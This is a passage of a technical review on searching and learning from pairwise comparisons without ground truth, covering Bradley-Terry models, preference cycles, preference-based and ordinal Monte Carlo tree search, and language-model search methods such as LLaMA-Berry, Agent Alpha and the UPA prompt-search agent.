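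*On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023) uses a navigation app to illustrate what a ranking leaves out. Directions at every junction will get a driver to the destination, but they do not give the travel time. Similarly, an agent with only comparisons has no estimate of how far it has left to go when it must decide whether to stop.

### What Bradley-Terry can recover

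The Bradley-Terry model can recover how much better one result is than another from a judge's verdicts, as long as the judge's verdicts on the same pair sometimes differ. Suppose the verdicts follow the model, with qualities equal to the payoffs in the example. The judge then prefers a result of 3 to a result of 0 about 95 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 3, and prefers 10 to 3 about 99.9 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 7. A's average lead over B is therefore 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3, or 1. This calculation needs no zero point because it uses only gaps.

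However, the agent has to fit the model to results, not to actions. If it only counts how often each action wins, B still wins 57 per cent of the time, and its fitted quality is about 0.3 higher than A's. Colaço Carr and colleagues make the general point that the policy most likely to win under the Bradley-Terry model is not always the one with the highest average reward.

Large gaps are hard to measure. With a gap of 7, the worse result wins about once in 1,100 comparisons, so an agent that makes 100 comparisons will probably never see it win. Its data would then fit a gap of 20 even better than a gap of 7. Candidates of intermediate quality can help. With a gap of 2, the worse result wins 12 per cent of the time, so the agent can measure several small gaps and add them together.

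A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair of outcomes doesn't reveal how much better one is than the other. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove this with three outcomes. The judge always prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the first to the third. One action is a gamble that leads to the first or the third outcome with equal probability, and the other is a safe action that always leads to the second. The verdicts are consistent with qualities of 0.5, 0 and −1, in which case the gamble averages −0.25 and the safe action is better. They are equally consistent with 1, 0 and −0.5, in which case the gamble averages 0.25 and is better.

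This can easily happen with a language model, because developers often set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, close to zero. Raising the temperature brings back some variation, but the Bradley-Terry model assumes that a judge's choices vary more when two candidates are closer in quality. If the choices vary because the candidates are long or unfamiliar, the fitted gaps will reflect length or unfamiliarity instead of quality.

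The agent also has to know the link function, the rule that turns a gap in quality into a win rate. Bradley-Terry uses a logistic curve, but Wang and colleagues give win rates of 70, 80 and 90.3 per cent among three outcomes that fit a different curve just as well. Under the logistic curve, a gamble between the best and the worst outcome beats the middle one only if the chance of the best is above 62.1 per cent. Under the other curve, 60 per cent is enough. At 61 per cent, the two curves therefore recommend different actions. (Wang and colleagues print the probabilities of the best and worst outcomes the wrong way round, and the example fails as printed.)

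At least in this example, using the wrong curve changes the decision only when the two actions are almost equally good. With the judge that always gives the same answer to the same comparison, the break-even probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### When no candidate is best

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a search that relies on a ranking has none to use. Hill climbing may replace B with A, A with C, and C with B, making three apparent improvements but ending where it started. In a knockout tournament among the three, whichever candidate sits out the first match wins. If A and B meet first, for example, A wins and then loses to C. Joppen and Fürnkranz point out that a tree search based on preferences also ends up with a consistent policy in such cases, but only because the shape of the tree breaks the cycle.

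A sensible rule for comparing plans can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose a judge compares plans on correctness, cost and speed, and picks the one that is better on two of the three. From best to worst, three plans rank A, B, C on correctness; B, C, A on cost; and C, A, B on speed. A then beats B on correctness and speed, B beats C on correctness and cost, and C beats A on cost and speed. Colaço Carr and colleagues trace this rule to a 1954 paper by the mathematician Kenneth May. They add that a majority vote can be cyclic even if every voter is consistent, so using a panel of judges doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking. Language-model judges also produce cycles on their own.

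Game theory offers a substitute, the von Neumann winner, which always exists even when no option is best. It is a policy, usually a randomized one, that wins at least half the time on average against every other policy. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, the von Neumann winner chooses each with probability one third, as a good player does in rock, paper, scissors.

This is little help to an agent that has to return one plan, because whichever plan it draws, the judge prefers another. A von Neumann winner also may not have the highest average reward. Wang and colleagues note that it does when a hidden reward determines the preferences and actions have deterministic results. In the example with uncertain payoffs, the von Neumann winner is B, which wins 60 per cent of the time but has a lower average payoff.

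### What the guarantees require

Comparisons can carry less information than scores and still be more useful, if the judge makes fewer mistakes when comparing. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this with human workers in seven tasks, five of which had answers known to the researchers. For each task, they recruited 100 people and randomly assigned them to give numbers or pick the larger of two. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

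| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when giving numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |

People who compared directly made fewer errors in every task than people who gave numbers, so they evidently were not working out two numbers and then comparing them. They were also faster, with a median time of 84 seconds for city distances against 305 seconds for those who gave numbers, even though each comparison covered two questions.

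Shah and colleagues then tried to recover the actual quantities from the answers of five workers who made comparisons and five who gave numbers. For city distances, the comparisons produced about half the squared error (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the two groups had erred about equally often, the results were almost equal. Before measuring the error, they rescaled both the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, so the test did not penalise comparisons for lacking a zero point and a unit.

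Their theory implies that comparisons are better than scores if their noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores, regardless of the number of items or judgments. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) restates this condition in terms of the two noise levels and the range of qualities. The 2014 bounds are too loose to show how low the noise must be in practice. If qualities lie within one unit of zero and the noise is also one unit, the upper bound on the error from comparisons is more than 500 million times the lower bound. Shah and colleagues instead recommend measuring the noise on a few items with known answers, which uses ground truth before the search begins.

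It also matters which candidates the judge compares. If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of candidates, the search cannot estimate the gap in quality between them. A tree search that compares only siblings has this problem, because it can rank each set of siblings but cannot choose between distant branches. One comparison between the groups is enough in principle, but every estimate of the gap then depends on it. Shah and colleagues estimate that when a single pair joins two groups, the error grows with the cube of the number of candidates, rather than the square.

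Uneven data can lead to a bad final selection too. In the setting that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the fitted Bradley-Terry qualities become accurate for the kinds of candidates that appear in the data. But an agent that chooses the candidate with the highest fitted quality can still get at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best choice would give, however much data it has, because the highest estimate may belong to a candidate that the judge has rarely compared and that looks good by luck. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by lowering the estimates for poorly tested candidates. Their guarantee also requires the data to cover the good candidates reasonably well.

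Wang and colleagues show that an agent can often use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to learn from comparisons. They place a program between the algorithm and the judge.

1. Keep every reward function that is consistent with the verdicts so far.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory, check whether these functions nearly agree on how much better it is than a fixed reference trajectory.
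3. If they agree, return that difference without consulting the judge.
4. If they disagree, have the judge compare the two trajectories many times, convert the win rate into a difference, and discard the reward functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm needs no more attempts in the environment than it would with true rewards, and the number of comparisons does not grow with the number of attempts. All its rewards are relative to the reference trajectory. If someone could correctly label the reference as just good enough, that one label would also give the agent a standard for stopping.

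The result requires that the true reward belong to a known class of functions and that the link function be known and never too flat. With the logistic curve, each extra unit in the range of rewards multiplies the bound on the number of comparisons by about seven, although Wang and colleagues suspect that a better analysis would reduce this. The result also concerns learning a policy over many attempts, whereas a language-model agent usually has one task and a few dozen candidates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes theory that favours comparisons over ratings. Under one model of how people give ratings, a method that learns from ratings never closes the gap to the best policy, but this conclusion depends on the errors the model assumes.

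*Best-of-N* has a simpler guarantee, which suits language models better. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) studies a knockout tournament in which a model writes *N* answers, a judge compares each pair *K* times, and the majority winner advances. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and the judge prefers any right answer to any wrong one with probability *q*, which is above one half. Then

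$$P(\text{wrong result}) \le (1-p)^N + \lceil \log_2 N \rceil \, e^{-2K(q-1/2)^2}$$

The first term is the chance that none of the answers is right. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a right answer loses a match in any round. If 10 per cent of answers are right and the judge is right 90 per cent of the time, then with 64 answers and 25 comparisons per match, the risk of a wrong result is at most about 0.3 per cent. A judge that is right only 60 per cent of the time needs 400 comparisons per match for the same bound.

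The tournament needs no scores or link function. Cycles among the wrong answers do no harm either, because a right answer tends to beat all of them. But *q* has to be above one half on the problem at hand, not just on average over many problems. If the judge finds a particular wrong answer more convincing than the right one, repeating the comparison makes the mistake more likely.

Repeating a comparison helps only if the verdicts vary independently. The experiments ran comparisons at a temperature of 0.1, so a second verdict on the same pair probably added little. Having the judge reason before deciding worked better than asking for an immediate verdict, especially with larger budgets. Even if every comparison is correct, a tournament always returns a winner, so it cannot show that all the answers are wrong.

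Colaço Carr and colleagues extend the theory to tasks with many steps and no fixed end. They compare two policies by taking a random moment from the long run of each and asking which situation and action is preferable, and by how much. A policy is a solution if it does not lose to any other policy on average. They prove that, even when preferences are cyclic, there is always a solution that depends only on the current state, and that a computer can find it in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. These results require a finite environment in which a policy's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts, and a known margin of preference for every pair of situations.

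A practical version, Hedged Policy Iteration, was tested on 13 simulated robot tasks, most of them 2,048 steps long. Two variants were compared with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), an earlier method that gets its preference signal only at the end of an attempt. On the 11 standard tasks, the variant that limits the size of each update learned clearly faster than SPPO on seven and more slowly on one. Both variants also learned faster than SPPO on the other two tasks, which have cyclic preferences. In one of these, a walking robot is rated better for being tall than fast, fast than stable, and stable than tall, and the solution is to spend a third of the time in each condition.

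On the 11 standard tasks, the margin was the difference between the true rewards, so the results are not evidence about learning without a true reward. With such margins, the variant that did well on seven tasks has the same objective as Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. In a further test, the methods learned from a preference model trained on 100,000 comparisons, and the advantage over SPPO remained. But those comparisons came from trajectories the methods had produced while training with the true margins.

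The most useful result for agents comes from Colaço Carr and colleagues, who varied the number of steps over which the method averaged the preference signal, from one step to the whole attempt. In most environments, averaging over more steps gave worse results, because a single verdict on a long trajectory does not show which steps deserve the credit. An agent would therefore benefit from a judge that can compare individual steps, but a language model often has much less evidence when it judges unfinished work.

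## How does tree search work on comparisons alone?

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) averages results, so it has to be modified to run on comparisons. In Joppen and colleagues' 2018 version, each node keeps a table of wins between its actions instead of an average for each action. The search also tries two actions per visit to a node instead of one, because a single rollout (a playout that may stop before the end of the game) gives it nothing to compare.

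### Two actions at every node

One iteration of preference-based MCTS has the same four steps as the original.

1. Selection: at the root, choose two actions. If an action leads to a node that is already in the tree, choose two actions there as well, and so on down.
2. Expansion: wherever an action leads to a new state, add that state to the tree.
3. Rollout: from each new state, play random moves until the game ends or the rollout reaches its length limit.
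4. Backpropagation: at each node on the way back up, compare the results of its two actions and record a win for the better one, or half a win each for a tie. Pass only the preferred result to the parent.

Suppose the search picks actions *a* and *b* at the root, where *a* leads to a known node and *b* to a new one. At the known node it picks *c* and *d*, which both lead to new nodes, so it runs three rollouts, from *b*, *c* and *d*. If the rollout from *c* beats the one from *d*, the search then compares only the rollout from *c* with the one from *b*, and records the outcome at the root as *a* against *b*.

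If nodes passed both results up, the number of comparisons at the root would grow exponentially with the depth of the tree, and one noisy iteration could outweigh all the earlier ones. Joppen and colleagues also considered passing up a random result, or the result of the action with the best record so far, but passing up the winner of the comparison worked substantially better in preliminary experiments.

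Passing the best rollout up the tree favours actions that the search has already explored. The search may compare the best of four rollouts from an explored action with the only rollout from a new one. Even if all five are equally good on average, the best of four wins 80 per cent of the time. This is reasonable in a puzzle without chance, because the agent can play the best continuation it has found. Where results depend on luck, the explored action gets credit just for having been tried more often.

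### Choosing which two to compare

The search picks each pair using relative UCB, a rule from Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*. They designed it for problems such as finding the best of several search-engine ranking methods from pairwise results. Unlike earlier rules, it doesn't require the number of comparisons to be known in advance. This suits tree search, where there is no way to know beforehand how often the search will return to a node.

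For each pair of actions *i* and *j*, the rule computes an optimistic estimate of how often *i* beats *j*:

$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times *i* has beaten *j*, $n_{ij}$ the number of times the two have been compared, $t$ the number of visits to the node, and $\alpha$ a constant that sets the amount of exploration. As in ordinary UCB, the bonus shrinks each time the pair is compared and grows slowly when the node is visited without comparing them. A pair that has never been compared gets a high value so that the search will try it. An action's estimate against itself is always 0.5.

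An action is a possible Condorcet winner if its estimate against every other action is at least 0.5. The node picks one of these actions at random, but if its previous pick is still a possible winner, that action has a one-half chance of being picked again. The node then pairs the chosen action with the opponent that has the highest estimate against it.

The table shows an example node with three actions after 20 visits, with $\alpha$ set to 0.2. Each cell gives the row action's wins over the column action, followed by the optimistic estimate.

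| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 6 wins, 1.02 | 5 wins, 1.15 |
| B | 2 wins, 0.52 | 0.50 | 4 wins, 0.98 |
| C | 1 win, 0.48 | 2 wins, 0.65 | 0.50 |

C is ruled out because even its optimistic estimate against A is below 0.5, which leaves A and B as possible winners. A's hardest rival is B (0.52) and B's hardest rival is A (1.02), so the node compares A with B whichever it picks.

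Suppose A wins. B has now won two of its nine comparisons with A, and its estimate against A drops to 0.48. That leaves A as the only possible winner, and the highest estimate against A is its own 0.50. The node therefore plays A alone, with one rollout and no comparison. After eight such visits, the rising visit count pushes C's estimate against A back above 0.5. The node then compares A with C, which has been compared with A less often than B has.

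Zoghi and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner and $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the number of comparisons involving other actions grows only logarithmically with time. The proof assumes fixed win rates, but win rates in a tree shift as the search finds better moves further down, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly. Joppen and colleagues also allow any positive $\alpha$, not just values above 0.5. If the true preferences form a cycle, every action eventually has an estimate below 0.5 against some other action, and relative UCB then picks the first action in the comparison at random.

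### What the branching costs

Ordinary MCTS follows one path per iteration. If that path passes through *n* nodes, the preference-based version may have to visit a binary subtree of 2ⁿ − 1 nodes with 2ⁿ⁻¹ trajectories. For a ten-node path, adding one entry to the root's table can take up to 1,023 nodes and 512 rollouts. The growth slows once the search consistently selects a single action at some nodes, because those nodes stop branching.

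The tables are also slow to fill. With ten actions, MCTS has a first estimate of each after ten visits, while a node that compares pairs needs 45 visits to cover every pair once. Relative UCB can't shorten this by inferring one comparison from others. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, it still has no information about A against C.

Joppen and colleagues tested whether the preference-based search justifies its extra branching by comparing it with ordinary MCTS on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid until they are in order. Both searches cut their rollouts short and used the same heuristic, which estimates the number of moves left from how far each tile is from its place. Ordinary MCTS used the estimate itself, while the preference-based search used only which of two positions had the lower estimate, or that they tied. Both were limited to the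 same number of simulated moves, from 100 to 5 million per real move, so the preference-based search's extra branching counted against its limit.

With the best settings for each allowance of simulated moves, the preference-based and scored searches won about equally often. Up to about 1,000 moves, both lost most games, and the scored search did somewhat better. Above that, the preference-based search was typically slightly ahead. It was also less sensitive to its settings, and one at the 80th percentile did almost as well as the best. The scored search did considerably worse at the 80th percentile than at its best, apparently because most settings left it stuck in positions that looked good but did not lead to a win. With poor settings and a large allowance, however, the preference-based search improved more slowly, and Joppen and colleagues suspect that branching was the cause.

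Discarding the size of the differences did little harm here, but the conditions were favorable. The heuristic is consistent, so the comparisons contained no cycles or random errors. The experimenters also used true rewards, since they counted games won to find the best of 40 settings.

### Back to a single path

The search doesn't need two rollouts per iteration if it stores the results of earlier ones. In *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Joppen and Fürnkranz store at each node how often each of its actions led to each outcome. The search can then follow one path per iteration, as ordinary MCTS does, and compare the new outcome with all the earlier ones.

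From these counts, the node estimates the chance that a random outcome of action *a* is better than a random outcome of action *b*, counting a tie as half:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\left(P(\text{worse than } o \mid b) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(o \mid b)\right)$$

The Borda score of *a* is the average of this chance over all the other actions. It replaces the average reward in the UCT rule, and the exploration term stays the same.

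In an example from Joppen and Fürnkranz, three rollouts of one action scored 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and three of another scored 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. Ordinary MCTS chooses the first action because its average is higher, 0.4 against 0.3. But the first action wins only three of the nine possible pairings, so the ordinal search chooses the second. The right choice depends on whether the size of a win matters, and when outcomes involve chance, their order alone can mislead. Joppen and Fürnkranz wanted ordinal search for games in which averaging makes an agent too cautious. A few deaths while jumping over a gap can pull the average for jumping below that for standing still, even if jumping usually works.

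A Borda score always lies between 0 and 1, so it stays on a similar scale to the exploration term. But it measures an action only against the alternatives at the same node, so an action that scores 0.8 at one node may be worse than one that scores 0.4 at another. MCTS can tolerate this because its selection rule only compares actions at the same node.

The method requires a single ranking of all the outcomes at a node, which is more than a judge that compares two candidates at a time provides. In a game, the score gives this ranking. A language-model judge would have to insert each new outcome into the ranking, which takes several comparisons and works properly only if its verdicts contain no cycles.

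Joppen and Fürnkranz tested the methods on seven video games, each with four different limits on the number of simulator calls. They tuned every method separately for each of the 28 combinations and ranked the methods by win rate and game score. In the 2021 version of the paper, ordinal MCTS had an average rank of 1.6 among five methods, ahead of ordinary MCTS (2.5) and preference-based MCTS (3.5). Its advantage is smaller when the published win rates are averaged over the seven games.

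| Simulator calls | Ordinal MCTS | Ordinary MCTS | Preference-based MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 73.9% | 73.2% | 54.6% |
| 500 | 78.6% | 77.1% | 61.4% |
| 1,000 | 83.2% | 80.4% | 65.4% |
| 10,000 | 92.5% | 91.8% | 88.2% |

Ordinal MCTS won barely more often than ordinary MCTS. Its better rank came largely from higher scores in games that both methods nearly always won. The preference-based search was far behind with 250 calls and close with 10,000, as expected if branching was its main problem. The gap at 250 calls matters for language-model agents because they can rarely run thousands of simulated steps.

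The 2019 version also tested standard MCTS with the rewards at each node rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This did no better than MCTS without rescaling, so the ordinal method's advantage doesn't come from rescaling. Updating a Borda score took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average, but this matters little when each simulated step is slow. Outcomes were ranked by the games' own scores and results, so this is another test in which the comparisons were always correct.

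### Comparing finished solutions

Language models made it easier to keep old results for comparison, because their solutions are text that a judge can reread at any time. *LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) solves mathematics problems by searching a tree in which every node is a complete solution. The model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, criticises a solution and rewrites it, and the new version becomes a child of the old one. The search follows one path per iteration, chosen by the usual UCT rule.

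A separate model, based on Gemma-2-2B, compares pairs of solutions. Its probability of outputting "Yes" when asked whether one solution is better than the other is used as the probability that the first one wins. UCT requires a number for each node, so Zhang and colleagues convert these comparisons into scores with a method they call Enhanced Borda Count.

1. Make a table of which solution beats which, counting a probability of at least 0.5 as a win.
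2. Fill in implied wins: if A beats B and B beats C, count A as beating C.
3. Rank the solutions by how many others they beat, and break ties with the model's direct comparison of the two.
4. Convert the ranks to an even scale from 1 for the best solution to 0 for the worst.

The node's value is 90 per cent this global score and 10 per cent its win rate against its neighbours in the tree. Unlike the Borda scores in ordinal MCTS, the global score covers solutions from all branches. It is still relative, so the best of twenty wrong solutions gets a score of 1.

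If the table already has a verdict for every pair, the second step changes it only when the verdicts contradict each other, and then it can do harm. Suppose the right order of four solutions is A, B, C, D and the model gets every pair right except that it prefers D to A. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. The second step follows this chain and counts every solution as beating every other, so one error in six verdicts produces a four-way tie. The tie-break then relies on the same contradictory comparisons.

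The search uses no true reward, but training the comparison model used many labels. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 7.78 million pairs, some from PRM800K, where people had marked the quality of each step, and the rest from OpenMathInstruct-1, where the labels show whether the final answer is correct. The researchers removed problems that might overlap with the test sets.

The gain from this model looks large. The table shows the share of problems solved on GSM8K (school mathematics) and AIME 2024 (30 problems from a competition for strong high-school students).

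| Method | GSM8K, 8 rollouts | GSM8K, 16 rollouts | AIME, 8 rollouts | AIME, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting, no tree | 78.9% | 78.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tree search, model scores its own solutions | 82.0% | 81.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tree search, trained comparison model | 95.0% | 96.1% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

What "solved" means in these results is unclear. Zhang and colleagues define it as having a solution that passes the check, which might count a problem if any solution in the tree is right. Elsewhere they attribute the same figures to the solution that the comparison model picks. The result on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, suggests that any correct solution counts. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 92.4 per cent, while OpenAI's much stronger o1 scored 78.0, and sixteen attempts at a four-way choice will usually include the right answer.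 Yet in the row without the comparison model, the GSM8K result falls slightly as the rollouts double, which is hard to explain if any correct solution counts. If the rows used different measures, the table exaggerates the gain.

A majority vote over the solutions in the tree is easier to interpret because it selects an answer without labels. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, a 16-rollout search by the older LLaMA-3-8B got 39.6 per cent right by majority vote, compared with 33.8 per cent for a vote over 128 independent answers. The same search scored 63.8 per cent on the headline measure.

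Even if the whole gain is real, it may not come from comparing. The trained model replaced LLaMA's untrained self-scores, so the search switched from scores to comparisons and gained the benefit of millions of labels at the same time. A fairer test would train a scoring model and a comparison model on the same labels. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) does this for MCTS on mathematics problems. Both of its reward models start from final-answer labels, which a search turns into a value for each step. One model learns to predict these values, and the other learns only to order the steps within a context. The model trained on orderings guided the search better, but this is weak evidence because each method had only one search run. That model also gives each step a single score during the search, so it uses comparisons only in training.

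### Judges without special training

*Empirical-MCTS* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained comparison model with a general language model, which compares each new solution with its parent. The model writes criteria for the problem, criticises both solutions against them, then weights the criteria and scores each solution from 0 to 10. The Bradley-Terry formula calculates a chance of winning from these two scores, not from a count of wins over repeated verdicts, so a one-point lead always gives 73 per cent. The search combines this percentage with an Enhanced Borda Count over the whole tree.

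The judge also rewrites the instructions for the next attempt, based on why one solution beat the other, and adds lessons to a memory that carries over to later problems. No labels train the judge or enter the memory. A wrong verdict can add a false lesson, however, and Lu and colleagues warn that false lessons could mislead later searches.

With DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, the method solved 73.3 per cent of AIME 2025, compared with 70.0 per cent for repeated sampling and 63.3 per cent for LLaMA-Berry. The test has 30 problems, so the method solved one more than repeated sampling and three more than LLaMA-Berry. On MathArena Apex, a much harder set, the method scored 4.17 per cent, LLaMA-Berry 2.08 per cent and repeated sampling 0. These scores are consistent with two, one and zero successes in 48 attempts. Gemini 3 Flash gained more on the same set, rising from 19.8 to 35.4 per cent at about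 three and a half times the cost, but Lu and colleagues don't report a score for repeated sampling with that model at the same cost.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the memory and the rewritten instructions. With gpt-oss-120b and eight rollouts, the complete method solved 76.7 per cent of AIME 2025. Without those two parts it solved 63.3 per cent, and it solved 56.7 per cent when it also scored solutions one at a time against fixed criteria instead of comparing them. The drop from 63.3 to 56.7 per cent is the closest to a test of comparison itself, but it amounts to two problems, and the change of criteria may account for some of it.

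*Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) provides a cleaner test with an agent that operates a desktop computer. After expanding a node, the search shows the judge all the sibling actions together with the screens they led to, and the judge gives each a value between −1 and 1. With GPT-5-mini, the agent completed 64.3 per cent of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. When the judge scored each sibling separately and everything else stayed the same, it completed 58.0 per cent. The difference is about 23 tasks, larger than any difference in the AIME tests. The search also stops when "the task is successful". If the benchmark's own checker decides this, the agent has access to a true reward, which would probably raise both results but would not by itself explain the gap between them.

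The choice of which value to pass up the tree mattered even more. Tang and colleagues give each node the highest value found below it, and using the average instead cut the success rate to 45.4 per cent. Joppen and colleagues also found that passing up the winner worked best. As with code, one working sequence of actions is enough. But taking the highest value means comparing values from different groups of siblings, which the judge never saw together. Judging siblings together makes their values consistent within a group, but the search also treats those values as absolute scores when it compares groups.

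A search can instead fit a single Bradley-Terry scale to comparisons from across the tree. *UPA* (2026) does this by chaining the comparisons between parents and children. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) compares each new candidate with up to ten of the strongest candidates from any branch. The candidates are versions of a coding agent that rewrites its own program, and an untrained judge reads the full code of both versions in each comparison. The search uses only the ranks from the fitted scale, so errors in the size of the gaps matter only if they change the order.

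This search still uses a reward, because parent selection combines the judge's rank with each version's rank on 50 benchmark tasks. A version not yet tested temporarily uses its parent's result. With o3-mini as the coding model, the best agent solved 35.1 per cent of the Polyglot programming benchmark, compared with 29.8 per cent for a search without the judge. Three repeats with the judge gave between 32.0 and 35.6 per cent, so the gain may be only two or three points.

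The judge was more useful for final selection. In one search on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the highest-scoring version solved 19 of the 50 search tasks and the judge's choice solved 18. Over three runs of the full benchmark, the judge's choice averaged 36.7 per cent, while the other version averaged 28.1 per cent, slightly below the agent that the search started from. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the code that the judge had detected: the other version's main improvement, a step that checks the agent's work, was switched off by default.

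## Can a language-model agent search a tree without ground truth?

An agent can search a tree without ground truth, at least when the tree consists of prompts. *UPA*, by Peng, Zhao and colleagues, presents the Unsupervised Prompt Agent, which uses no labels to search or to choose its result. On five benchmarks, the agent scored higher than a planner that had the true reward. The size of that lead is uncertain because most of the competing figures come from another paper's experiments. The lead also nearly disappears when a stronger model carries out the prompts.

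### A tree of prompts

A prompt here is an instruction that a model receives with every question of a certain kind. In one benchmark, BBH-Navigate, the model must determine whether someone who follows a list of steps (say, one to the right, three to the left, two to the right) ends up back at the start. UPA begins with a short prompt to think step by step. For this benchmark, it returned a prompt with instructions to map each change of direction, calculate the net displacement and be clear about what "left" and "right" are relative to.

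Each node of the tree is a prompt, and each edge is a revision. GPT-4o writes the revisions. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, answers the questions under each prompt and also acts as the judge.

Searching over prompts is easier than searching over actions in an environment. Every node is a complete prompt, ready to use, whereas a web page three clicks into a site is only part of an attempt. The search can always return to an earlier prompt, but a web agent can't go back to the state before it placed an order. The search can also test each prompt on many questions, while a web agent usually has a single task.

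UPA runs its search once, in advance, and reuses the resulting prompt for all later questions of the same kind. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes UPA less suitable for one-off requests, and that the prompt may need updating if the questions change. UPA's results are therefore only indirect evidence about an agent that has to plan a single task.

### One iteration

UPA keeps the four steps of MCTS but changes what happens in the third.

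1. Selection: begin at the starting prompt. As long as the current node already has three children, move to the child with the highest selection score. Stop at the first node that has room for another child.
2. Expansion: answer five sampled questions under that node's prompt. Show GPT-4o the prompt and the answers, without saying which answers are right, and have it write one revised prompt.
3. Evaluation: answer another five questions under both the new prompt and its parent, and have the judge compare the two answers to each question.
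4. Backpropagation: average the five results, and add this average and one visit to the records of the new node and all its ancestors.

The judge sees the answers, not the prompts. It chooses one of five verdicts, from 5 (the first answer is much better) through 3 (a tie) to 1 (the second is much better). Language models often favour whichever answer they read first, so the judge compares each pair twice, once in each order. If $s_1$ is the verdict with the child's answer first and $s_2$ the verdict with it second, the result is

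$$y = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{s_1 + (6 - s_2)}{2} - 1\right)$$

This number, which Peng and colleagues call a soft win, runs from 0 to 1. If the judge slightly prefers the child's answer when it comes first (a score of 4) and calls a tie when it comes second (3), the soft win is 0.625. If the judge slightly prefers the first answer both times (4 and 4), the two preferences cancel out and the soft win is 0.5, the same as a tie.

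In ordinary MCTS, the third step would be a playout. *PromptAgent*, which has labels, does this by revising the prompt repeatedly. UPA would gain little from a playout because, without labels, it could only compare each further revision with its own parent. This would use up comparisons without showing how good the new node itself is. Comparing every new prompt with the starting prompt, to put them all on one scale, gave worse results because most revisions beat the starting prompt easily.

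The selection score for a node *v* with parent *u* is

$$Q(v) + 0.1\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}} - 0.2\,D(v)$$

where *Q* is the average of the results in the node's record, *N* is the number of visits, and *D* is the average similarity between the text of *v* and that of its siblings. The last term steers the search away from revisions that say almost the same thing. The exploration term is small. A child with 10 of its parent's 30 visits gets a bonus of about 0.06, so a modest lead in *Q* is enough to attract most of the search.

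Suppose the starting prompt has three children with results of 0.7, 0.55 and 0.4, and their texts are equally similar. The fourth iteration goes to the first child and revises it. If the revision gets 0.6 against its parent, the first child's average falls to 0.65. Its selection score is then 0.73, still above the second child's 0.67, so the fifth iteration also goes to that first child.

### Why the search does not pick the winner

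The search runs for 100 iterations and produces 100 new prompts. Ordinary MCTS would then use the statistics it had already collected to choose which candidate to return. UPA can't do this safely, because *Q* measures how much revisions tend to improve on their parent prompts, not how good the resulting prompts are. It averages the results of a node and all its descendants, each compared with its own parent. A branch can therefore have a high *Q* because it started from a bad prompt, which is easy to improve.

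The following example has two branches. In branch A, the first revision clearly beats the starting prompt, and its three children do not improve on it. In branch B, the first revision fails, and its three children correct its faults. The last column gives the quality of those three children on the Bradley-Terry scale, relative to the starting prompt.

| | First revision against the start | Its three children against it | Average *Q* | Quality of the three children |
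|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 0.8 | 0.5 each | 0.575 | +1.39 |
| Branch B | 0.2 | 0.8 each | 0.65 | 0 |

The search selects B, although B's best prompts are only as good as the starting prompt. Choosing the prompt with the best result against its own parent would not help, because B's three children have the same result, 0.8, as the first revision in A. To distinguish the branches, the agent has to consider every comparison along the path from the starting prompt to each later prompt.

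### Adding up a path

The Bradley-Terry model makes this possible. If π is the chance that a child beats its parent, the model implies that the gap in quality between them is the log-odds of π, the logarithm of π/(1 − π). Each node in a tree has exactly one path back to the start, so the gaps along that path add up:

$$\theta_v - \theta_{\text{start}} = \sum_{\text{edges from start to } v} \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

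The true value of π is unknown, and five questions per edge estimate it poorly. If a child wins all five outright, the observed rate is 1 and its log-odds are infinite, so a single lucky edge would put that child and all its descendants ahead of everything else.

UPA therefore treats π as uncertain. Before any comparisons, it considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). After *w* soft wins on *n* questions, its belief is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *w* and 1 + *n* − *w*. The mean and variance of the log-odds then have exact formulas:

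$$\mu = \psi(1+w) - \psi(1+n-w), \qquad \sigma^2 = \psi'(1+w) + \psi'(1+n-w)$$

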